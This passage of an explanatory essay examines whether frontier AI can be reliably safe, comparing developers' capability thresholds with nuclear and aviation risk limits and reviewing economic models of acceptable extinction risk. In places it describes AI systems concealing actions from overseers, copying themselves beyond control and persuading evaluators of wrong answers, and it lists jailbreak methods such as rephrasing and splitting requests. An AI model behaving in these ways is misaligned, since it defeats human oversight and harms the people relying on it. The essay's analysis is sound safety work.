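# Whether AI can be developed and deployed with reliable safety, and how safe would be safe enough

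## What the question asks

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer for someone. The most capable are known as frontier AI. The companies that build these systems have published plans for preventing catastrophic harms, such as biological attacks, large cyberattacks and systems that slip out of human control. Researchers disagree about whether frontier AI can be developed and deployed with reliable safety. Some think that safety can be proved mathematically, while others think that nobody knows a safe method. They also disagree about how much risk would be tolerable, since no complex technology is free of risk.

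### The parts of a safety claim

Much of this disagreement is easier to follow once someone writes the claim out in full. A safety claim is a statement that a named system, built and used in a named way, keeps the probability of a named harm below a threshold over a stated period. In symbols:

P(harm during the period | system, method, context of use) < T

Here T is the threshold and the vertical bar means "given". Whoever makes the claim also needs some confidence that the inequality is true.

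An engineer might claim, to use invented numbers, that a footbridge built to her drawings and inspected by the town every two years has less than one chance in 100,000 of collapsing over the next fifty years if only pedestrians cross it. She might be 99 per cent confident of this. Every part of the claim matters. If the town lets lorries across, the claim no longer applies. If she leaves out the period, a listener could take her figure as a yearly risk, which would come to about one in 2,000 over fifty years.

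The threshold for acceptable risk is easily confused with confidence that the threshold has been met. Suppose the engineer's analysis, if sound, gives a one in 100,000 chance of collapse, but there is a 1 per cent chance that she has made a serious mistake, in which case the bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in 1,000. That is a hundred times the figure she claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. When nobody understands a technology well, the risk from mistakes in the analysis can be far larger than the risk the analysis estimates.

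Engineers in other fields settle most of these parts before they assess any risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists them, drawing on established standards: the system's purpose and boundaries, its operating environment, its likely users, safety goals (for instance, that no single failure may kill anyone) and criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

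AI developers' published commitments tend to look different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives a typical example, in which a developer commits to adding stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This commitment has several gaps compared with the bridge example.

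| Part | The footbridge | The AI commitment |
|---|---|---|
| System | This bridge | A model, which developers then combine with tools, filters and other software |
| Method | The drawings, plus inspection every two years | Security, deployment controls and monitoring, with the details left open |
| Context of use | Pedestrians only | Almost any task, for almost anyone |
| Harm | Collapse | Use of such a weapon by people without expert training |
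| Period | Fifty years | None stated |
| Threshold | One in 100,000 | No probability; a level of ability in the model triggers the safeguards |
| Confidence | 99 per cent | None stated |

A risk threshold is a limit, stated as a probability and a severity of harm, above which an activity is not acceptable. Developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards. The substitution is defensible because testers can measure what a model can do, whereas any figure for the chance of a biological attack would be largely guesswork. But a capability threshold sets no limit on residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' frameworks typically lack the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there is no established mechanism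 for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

The context row is vague for a different reason. What a frontier model can do depends on how users prompt it, which tools they connect and what software others build on top, so nobody can list its uses the way a bridge engineer can list the traffic a bridge will carry. A developer could still list the foreseeable misuses, but most organisations do not do so systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

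### Four questions that people run together

"Can AI be safe?" is short for at least four questions:

- Does a safe method exist?
- Has anyone found it?
- Can its safety be shown to others?
- Would developers use it?

Safe AI is easy to build if it does not have to be useful. A model on a sealed computer that nobody ever consults will not hurt anyone. Developers already use a mild version of this idea, called sandboxing, in which they restrict what an AI system can do to the outside world. Sandboxing limits harm, but it also rules out any task that requires acting in that world. So whether safe AI can exist is an interesting question only for systems that do the work people want from them.

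A person can believe that a safe way to develop AI exists and also that every method now in use is unsafe. Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and pessimists arises because one side is talking about what is possible in principle and the other about what anyone knows how to do by next year.

Showing others that an AI system is safe is harder than making it safe. Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how it scored on internal tests, but outsiders often do not. Independent researchers cannot repeat the work because training a leading model costs too much. The usual proposal for giving outsiders assurance is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. In 2026, however, OpenAI described safety cases as an aspiration.

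Incentives also affect whether companies will develop and deploy AI safely. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the harms would fall on people who are not its customers. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A proof that a safe design is possible would not give a regulator reason to think that companies will use it in their next release.

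### Development and deployment

A safety claim also has to cover the right part of a system's life. Here, development includes training, testing and a company's internal use of a model, and deployment means release to people outside the company. Bengio and colleagues count internal use as a form of deployment, but grouping it with development keeps together everything that happens before outsiders can examine the model.

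An AI model can have dangerous abilities as soon as it is trained, so a catastrophe could begin before release, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it. A thief who copies the model obtains those abilities and can remove the safeguards. Companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, and the public knows little about how staff use them. If staff give such a system broad access to the company's computing infrastructure, it has opportunities to copy itself elsewhere that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

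Release exposes a model to hundreds of millions of users, some of them malicious, and to situations that no tester foresaw. The same few models underlie products in healthcare, finance and other sectors, so a single fault can appear in many places at once. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

### Why nobody can read a model's behaviour off its code

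Developers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then makes the model usable. Human raters score its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. For mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can replace the raters.

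Developers can therefore learn very little about a finished model's behaviour from the program that runs it. The program specifies how to multiply and add the weights, but the behaviour depends on the weights themselves, which are billions or trillions of unlabelled numbers. Each piece of information is spread across many units, so researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Interpretability tools give them some view inside the model, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these tools rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Developers also have no way to specify "be helpful and do no harm" as exactly as they can specify the training target "predict the next word", and a model that does very well at predicting words may do badly at being helpful and harmless. They mostly have to learn how a frontier model behaves by observing it,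 whereas the bridge engineer can calculate loads from her drawings.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse, which Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, is a person's deliberate use of a system to cause harm. The system may be working exactly as its makers designed it. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices build such weapons.

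Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It can arise even when nobody wants to cause harm. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that acts towards a goal with little supervision) to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong lesson from its training. In another experiment, the training itself rewarded the wrong thing. Feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were right, but the answers were not right more often.

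Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. The propensity could come from misalignment or from a person who instructs a system to evade control, so misuse can also lead to loss of control. The worst versions are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some experts find them plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked those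 abilities but were improving in the relevant areas.

A safety claim about one of these harms does not apply to the others. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens does little to stop an agent from concealing its actions from its overseers.

### Where the aspiration came from

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all early figures in computing, worried about machines escaping control long before there were any such machines to test. The wish for something like a guarantee came later. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for "Friendly AI", and researchers around him hoped for mathematical proof that a system's goals would stay benign as it improved itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has directed his demands more at companies and governments,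 arguing that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug makers must.

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the long-run future, approached the subject as a matter of strategy. *Crucial questions for longtermists* (Aird, 2020), a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists the questions on which their priorities depend. The closest entry to whether AI can be reliably safe is "How 'hard' is AI safety?", under which Aird asks how much anyone can infer from the failures so far. Another entry asks whether people will handle AI safety adequately without longtermists' help, perhaps because solving safety problems also makes systems more capable or more economically useful. These entries concern whether anyone can find a safe method and whether developers would use it. The post has no entry on how a developer could show other people that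 a system is safe.

### How reliable current safeguards are

According to the 2026 report, developers' safeguards were improving by the end of 2025 but still could not fully prevent AI systems from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for a crime. Users get around a model's refusals by rephrasing a request, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, or splitting it into steps that look innocent individually. One crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 such attacks that worked against leading models. By developers' own figures, the success rate of one common type of attack fell among models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but stayed relatively high.

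Bengio and colleagues also find that current techniques reduce errors that no attacker has caused, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. They see more promise in combining several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The report's contributors disagree about how adequate present safeguards will prove, and the report leaves open whether these safeguards will work on more capable systems.

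According to the report, systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. At the end of 2025, a developer could therefore choose a risk threshold but had no accepted way to show, with known confidence, that a frontier model stayed below it.

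## Numerical limits on risk in other industries and for AI

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation set numerical limits on risk decades ago, and people who want a limit for AI often borrow theirs. These limits are hard to apply to AI because they measure different risks from one another. One is a single person's chance of dying in a year, while another is the chance of one particular failure per hour of flight.

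### Nuclear power

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the guidelines as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). The revised guidelines set two limits. HSE does not allow a risk above the upper limit, and asks for no further spending on a risk below the lower one. If a risk falls between the two, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

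Each line is a person's yearly chance of dying because of one plant. HSE started with workers and found that the highest risk large groups ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers and judged that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times stricter. That gave 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a road accident. The lower line, 1 in a million, is roughly the risk of a fatal electric shock at home, which HSE believed does not change how people behave. HSE based the limits on risks people already lived with, not on a theory of what lives are worth.

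*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives these limits as risks "per plant-year", which is easy to misread because they apply to each person's risk. If 10,000 people lived beside a plant and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year, it would kill an average of one of them a year without exceeding anyone's limit.

Risks in most industries are far below the upper limit. HSE's later guide, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), puts the yearly risk of death for construction workers at about 1 in 21,000, and the public's risk from gas at about 1 in 1.5 million. The ALARP duty therefore matters more in practice than the limits. It comes from a 1974 Act of Parliament that requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats that phrase as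 equivalent to ALARP in its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). An operator can usually forgo a further precaution only if its cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

In an invented example, a £1 million backup pump would cut the yearly chance of an accident killing 100 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for forty years. It would prevent 100 × 0.00009 × 40 = 0.36 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £720,000, so the pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a cost 1.4 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the operator would probably have to fit the pump. HSE's guidance on *COMAH Safety Reports*, which covers major-hazard sites, adds that this judgement should take account of large numbers of people dying at once. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues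 find ALARP vague and think it encourages excessive caution.

### Aviation

Aviation's best-known limit is a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. It applies to any "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure that would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely.

*AMJ 25.1309*, an advisory text attached to Europe's former airworthiness code, gives most of the derivation. Historically there was about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system faults together should cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. Engineers can't check that total until they have analysed every system, so regulators wanted a separate limit for each failure. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes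 the last step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 possible failures of this kind and divide the total by 100, giving each failure a limit of one per billion flight hours.

The figure therefore combines an old accident rate with a round-number guess at how many failures there are. It does not directly measure a passenger's chance of dying, since most serious accidents had other causes. The federation starts from a historical rate four times higher but reaches the same limit because it aims to improve on the past. Testing cannot directly confirm a figure this small, so manufacturers have to combine evidence about components with analysis.

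### Curves for accidents that kill many people

Limits on one person's risk do not distinguish a plant that might kill one neighbour from a plant that might kill a thousand at once. To distinguish them, regulators use a frequency–severity curve, often called an FN-curve. It plots F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. The curve can only fall or stay level as N rises. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and the whole curve should lie under it.

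HSE proposed one point for such a line. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The simplest way to extend this to other sizes of accident is inverse proportion, so that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is

F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N per year.

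A hypothetical chemical plant can have three kinds of accident. On average, a small one that kills 5 people happens once every 1,000 years, a medium one that kills 60 happens once every 10,000 years, and a large one that kills 2,000 happens once every 100,000 years.

| Deaths (N) | Frequency of N or more deaths | Limit from the line | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1,000 + 1/10,000 + 1/100,000, or about 1 in 900 a year | 1 in 500 | Yes |
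| 60 | 1/10,000 + 1/100,000, or about 1 in 9,100 a year | 1 in 6,000 | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 200,000 | No |

The plant meets HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but its worst accident is twice as frequent as the extended line allows.

HSE took the criterion from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil, gas and chemical sites on the Thames. After Parliament had discussed the risks there and the operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 1992 HSE described that risk as about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties, but in 2001 it gave the same frequency for 50 deaths. The two accounts may be compatible, since casualties can include the injured, but basing the criterion on 1,500 deaths instead of 50 would make the limits thirty times looser.

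### Extending the line to human extinction

Eight billion deaths are 160 million times as many as 50. If the limit is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, it is 1/5,000 ÷ 160 million, or about 1.25 in a trillion a year, which is equivalent to once in 800 billion years.

The natural risk of human extinction may not meet such a standard. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) limits the chance that natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes would wipe out humanity, using little more than the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been about e^(−200,000/14,000), which is less than one in a million. So the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. This evidence could be biased,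 because only survivors can make the calculation, but the paper also checks the bound against the lifespans of related species and the frequency of mass extinctions. The extrapolated limit is about 57 million times stricter than this bound, although the true natural rate could be far below the bound.

HSE would not vouch for 1.25 in a trillion as a meaningful limit. It warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even risks such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Consultants to British industry, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, complain that such figures are misused even in industry.

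The result also depends heavily on choices that nobody has settled. Regulators who consider one large disaster worse than many small ones with the same total deaths use steeper lines. If the permitted frequency fell with the square of the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be about 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year. The starting points also vary. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, Britain's limit for a dangerous-goods transport accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. These lines also count only deaths, so they leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent, a loss that bears on how much existential risk could be worth accepting.

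HSE's limits for individuals are much easier to apply to extinction. If an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, every member of the public faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death from it, which is ten times HSE's upper limit for a single plant. Someone could argue that AI's benefits justify a looser limit than a power station's, but they would have to make that argument openly. HSE also defended its lower threshold, one in a million a year, by comparing it with background risk. Averaged over a lifetime, people have about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, so the threshold is a ten-thousandth of that risk. A ten-thousandth of the natural extinction bound would be 1 in 140 million a year.

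These methods give risk limits ranging from 1 in 10,000 a year to far below one in a trillion. They do not establish a threshold for AI, but all of these limits are far below several per cent.

### Proposals for AI

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, his term for the probability that the race to build AI more capable than humans ends in loss of control. He named it after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who had to consider whether the first atomic bomb test might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Compton later said he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. Tegmark's estimate for AI is above 90 per cent. It draws on experiments in 2025 in which he and colleagues had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in simple games. The weaker models often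 failed, but applying those results to the risk of losing control of AI in the real world requires many more assumptions. The Compton constant is an estimate of the probability of harm, and a safety claim also requires choosing a threshold to compare it with.

Stuart Russell argues that the limit on the risk of human extinction should be much stricter than the limit for a nuclear meltdown, and has mentioned figures of around 1 in 100 million a year. That is close to the figure from background risk above, though neither follows from the other.

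Koessler and colleagues propose a method that a company could use before anyone has a reliable estimate of risk. The company or a regulator first chooses a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the routes by which a system's abilities could lead to harm. They use the model to work out how capable a system could become before the risk crossed the threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level of capability becomes the capability threshold.

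Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk threshold allows an AI system to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts believe that ten groups a year would try, and that a model with a certain ability would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The added risk is 10 × 0.00009, or 9 in 10,000, which is nine times the limit. The company must therefore act before a model reaches that ability. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten of the groups from getting the model's help would reduce the added risk to 0.9 in 10,000, just under the limit. But if there were actually 100 groups, the added risk with the same safeguards would be nine times the limit, and no test of the model would reveal that the analysts had miscounted the groups.

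For that reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without dictating them. Companies would base most practical decisions on capability thresholds, which are easier to test against. A shared risk threshold would still help a company spend consistently on safety across different dangers. Without one, it might unknowingly set its capability threshold for hacking at a much higher level of risk than its threshold for biology.

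Whoever sets the threshold also has to specify which hazards it covers and over what period. American regulators first limited the risk from rocket launches to 30 in a million for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The two rules permit nearly the same total risk, although the second looks three times looser if only the numbers are compared. A one-year period would fit a company's business cycle but could miss a weapons project that takes several years.

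### What developers use

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capability or by estimated risk, and they have mostly chosen capability.

Several companies also judge their systems by marginal risk, which is the risk one system adds to what would exist without it. This is sensible in some cases, because a chatbot that repeats what any library holds adds little danger. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, provided that the company states the increase in absolute terms, since 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. But marginal risk can be misleading when the baseline includes other AI models. If two companies release models that give would-be attackers the same help,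 the two models together raise the risk. Yet each company can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, because an attacker could use the other one.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is unusual in publishing numerical criteria. Its 2025 framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. It also requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to state the opposite. These criteria are easy to check, but they are scores on tests and not probabilities of harm. If a model answered 5 per cent of restricted queries at random, a user who tried twenty separate queries would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one answer. The MASK criterion would pass a model that lied under pressure 49 per cent of the time. xAI would need a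 risk model to show that either score keeps the chance of catastrophe below any particular level.

The most detailed comparison of company frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' documents on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its own decisions. For each of the 780 scores, they published the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

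All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside the categories they had already defined, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. The graders also gave credit for having a commitment, without assessing its quality. Their standard came from an earlier SaferAI proposal modelled on nuclear power and aviation, and a co-author of that proposal helped with the grading. A company that thinks numerical risk limits are premature for AI would lose marks for that view. This is a weaker objection to the grading than it would otherwise be, because the graders would also have accepted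 measurable limits stated in words, and they found few.

### Objections to numerical limits

Many critics say any probability of an AI catastrophe is made up, and Koessler and colleagues largely concede this. AI companies have few past incidents to learn from, have poor models of how AI systems fail, and lack governments' intelligence about potential attackers. Nuclear figures contain guesswork too. HSE warns that a calculated 1 in a million chance of serious failure should not be taken literally, and means only that the chance is about a hundred times lower than risks people can judge from experience. It first put the chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million a year, then allowed for anything up to 1 in 100,000 because it could not then quantify factors such as human error. But HSE's engineers could build their estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers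 have no comparable data.

Aviation offers a precedent for this situation. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Capability thresholds paired with prescribed safeguards could play the same role for AI. But the precedent does not support a company's claim that its safeguards keep risk acceptable if the company has never said what level of risk it considers acceptable.

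Companies can also game numerical limits. A company that must show a risk below 1 in 10,000 has an incentive to arrive at 1 in 20,000, and the estimates are uncertain enough to let it. Fixing the threshold in advance stops the company from deciding afterwards that a high risk was acceptable, but it may still be tempted to bias the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, that companies bring in outside assessors, and that different assessors each estimate one stage of an attack without seeing the whole. Dividing the stages among assessors makes it harder to aim for a convenient total. It could also mislead, because a group skilled enough to complete one stage is more likely to complete the next, and assessors working separately may miss that. Companies can game capability tests too, for example by testing a model without giving it the tools that an attacker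 would use.

Some people object that the choice of threshold is political. HSE agreed, writing that weighing nuclear power's benefits against its risks was a matter for Parliament and the public, and it had put its first guidelines out for comment. A second public inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, then led HSE to adopt a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year for new nuclear stations. AI has had no equivalent process, so companies make the choice themselves each time they release a model. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits. However, the British procedure would not transfer easily, because most of the people exposed to a nuclear station could vote for the Parliament that approved it, whereas an American company's model could harm people in any country.

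The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argues that company frameworks imply unjustified confidence. A document that pairs each dangerous ability with a safeguard suggests that the company will recognise the danger in time and that the safeguard will work. A defender could reply that the plan doesn't need this confidence if the company stops whenever it cannot show that the safeguard is good enough. Under the SaferAI standard, companies should commit to stopping in such cases. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who would decide. For loss of control, companies mostly described open research problems instead of safeguards.

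## How much existential risk could be worth accepting

British regulators based their limits mostly on risks that people already lived with. Economists and philosophers have instead asked how valuable AI could be and worked out how large a chance of extinction would cancel the benefit. Their answers range from almost zero to 97 per cent, mostly because they disagree about whose lives count and how much extra wealth or years of life are worth.

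### The cut-off for a single gamble

Suppose humanity must either build an advanced AI system now or never build one. Let V0 be the value of the future without AI and V1 its value if AI goes well, and count extinction as zero. If the chance of extinction is d, the expected value of building the system is (1 − d) × V1. Building it is better than not building it when

(1 − d) × V1 > V0, or equivalently d < 1 − V0/V1.

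If AI would make the future 5 per cent better, the cut-off is 1 − 100/105, or about 4.8 per cent. If AI would make the future ten times as good, the cut-off is 90 per cent.

Only the ratio matters, so the answer depends on how one measures value. Counting every year of life equally gives odd results, because it implies that people should be indifferent to a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would take that bet.

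A risk below the cut-off can still be a bad one to take, because there are usually options besides building now and never building. Suppose V0 is 100, V1 is 200 and the risk is 10 per cent. Building now has an expected value of 180, far better than the 100 from never building. But if waiting a few years would halve the risk and reduce V1 to 195, the expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 195, or about 185. Similarly, under Britain's ALARP duty, an operator whose risk is below the upper limit must still take reasonable precautions.

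### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones put numbers on this trade-off. In his simpler model, a planner chooses how many years to run advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration.

The planner should stop once a year of life is worth more than ten times a year's consumption, because a 1 per cent chance of losing the year then outweighs a 10 per cent gain in consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption, so the planner should start. When to stop depends on how quickly the value of life rises as people get richer, which depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls. Economists measure how quickly that benefit falls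 with a number, γ (gamma).

When γ is 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, and reaches ten times consumption only when people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent.

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, which Jones (2025) explains by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. On Jones's scale, life today is worth 6 a year, doubling consumption would raise that to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the planner accepts a 2 per cent chance.

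The results also depend heavily on the made-up figure for risk. If it is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, the planner should not run the AI at all, even with log utility.

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, so the cut-off formula applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. For γ = 2, the future is worth 325 in Jones's units without AI and about 342 if AI raises growth to 10 per cent. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent. If AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the future would be worth 350 and the cut-off would be only 7.1 per cent.

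| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The cut-offs rise sharply if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra consumption, but not of extra years of life. Extra years can also be compared directly with the risk, because a death from cancer counts the same as a death caused by AI.

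These higher figures assume that without AI the death rate would never fall. If ordinary medicine would halve it as soon as AI would, the cut-off for γ = 2 and 10 per cent growth would fall back to about 4 per cent. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he accepts that their view could justify lower cut-offs.

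The second model leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024) includes pauses in an extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. Houlden later found a coding error in the pause results, and the corrected code shows that some pause is best in cases where the original table had none.

### Paying to lower the risk

The same values can show how much it is worth spending to make AI safer. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, as Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Spread over two decades, it comes to about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

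That sum would be worth paying only if it eliminated the risk. If the available research could remove just a tenth of the risk, it would be worth spending about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Jones's model allows for such limits, and in most of the cases he considers, it justifies spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

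### Counting future generations

Longtermists also count the people who could live in the future. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated how many there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk matters more than moving quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last one billion years, a 1 per cent chance of losing it would be as bad, on average, as losing ten million years of it. So a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of over ten million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more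 than about one in a billion.

The main drawback of waiting, on this view, is that something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) weighs that danger against the risk from AI. Suppose other catastrophes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting reduces the total risk until the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, because another year would then remove only 0.1 percentage points of AI risk and add about as much risk from other catastrophes. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. A longtermist can therefore accept some risk, but needs a good reason to think that waiting longer would not help.

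Jones's results vary more when he puts more weight on the future. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and it approaches zero as he discounts the future less. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off rises to 91 per cent. In a simpler version, a fixed number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for that. Both results assume that the alternative to AI now is short lives for ever. Someone who cared about the next billion years would have little reason to accept that assumption, since humanity could wait a century for safer AI and still have nearly all of those longer lives.

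### Counting only people alive today

Many people do not think failing to create future people is a loss in the way death is. Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts only effects on particular people. If only people alive now count, delay is far worse.

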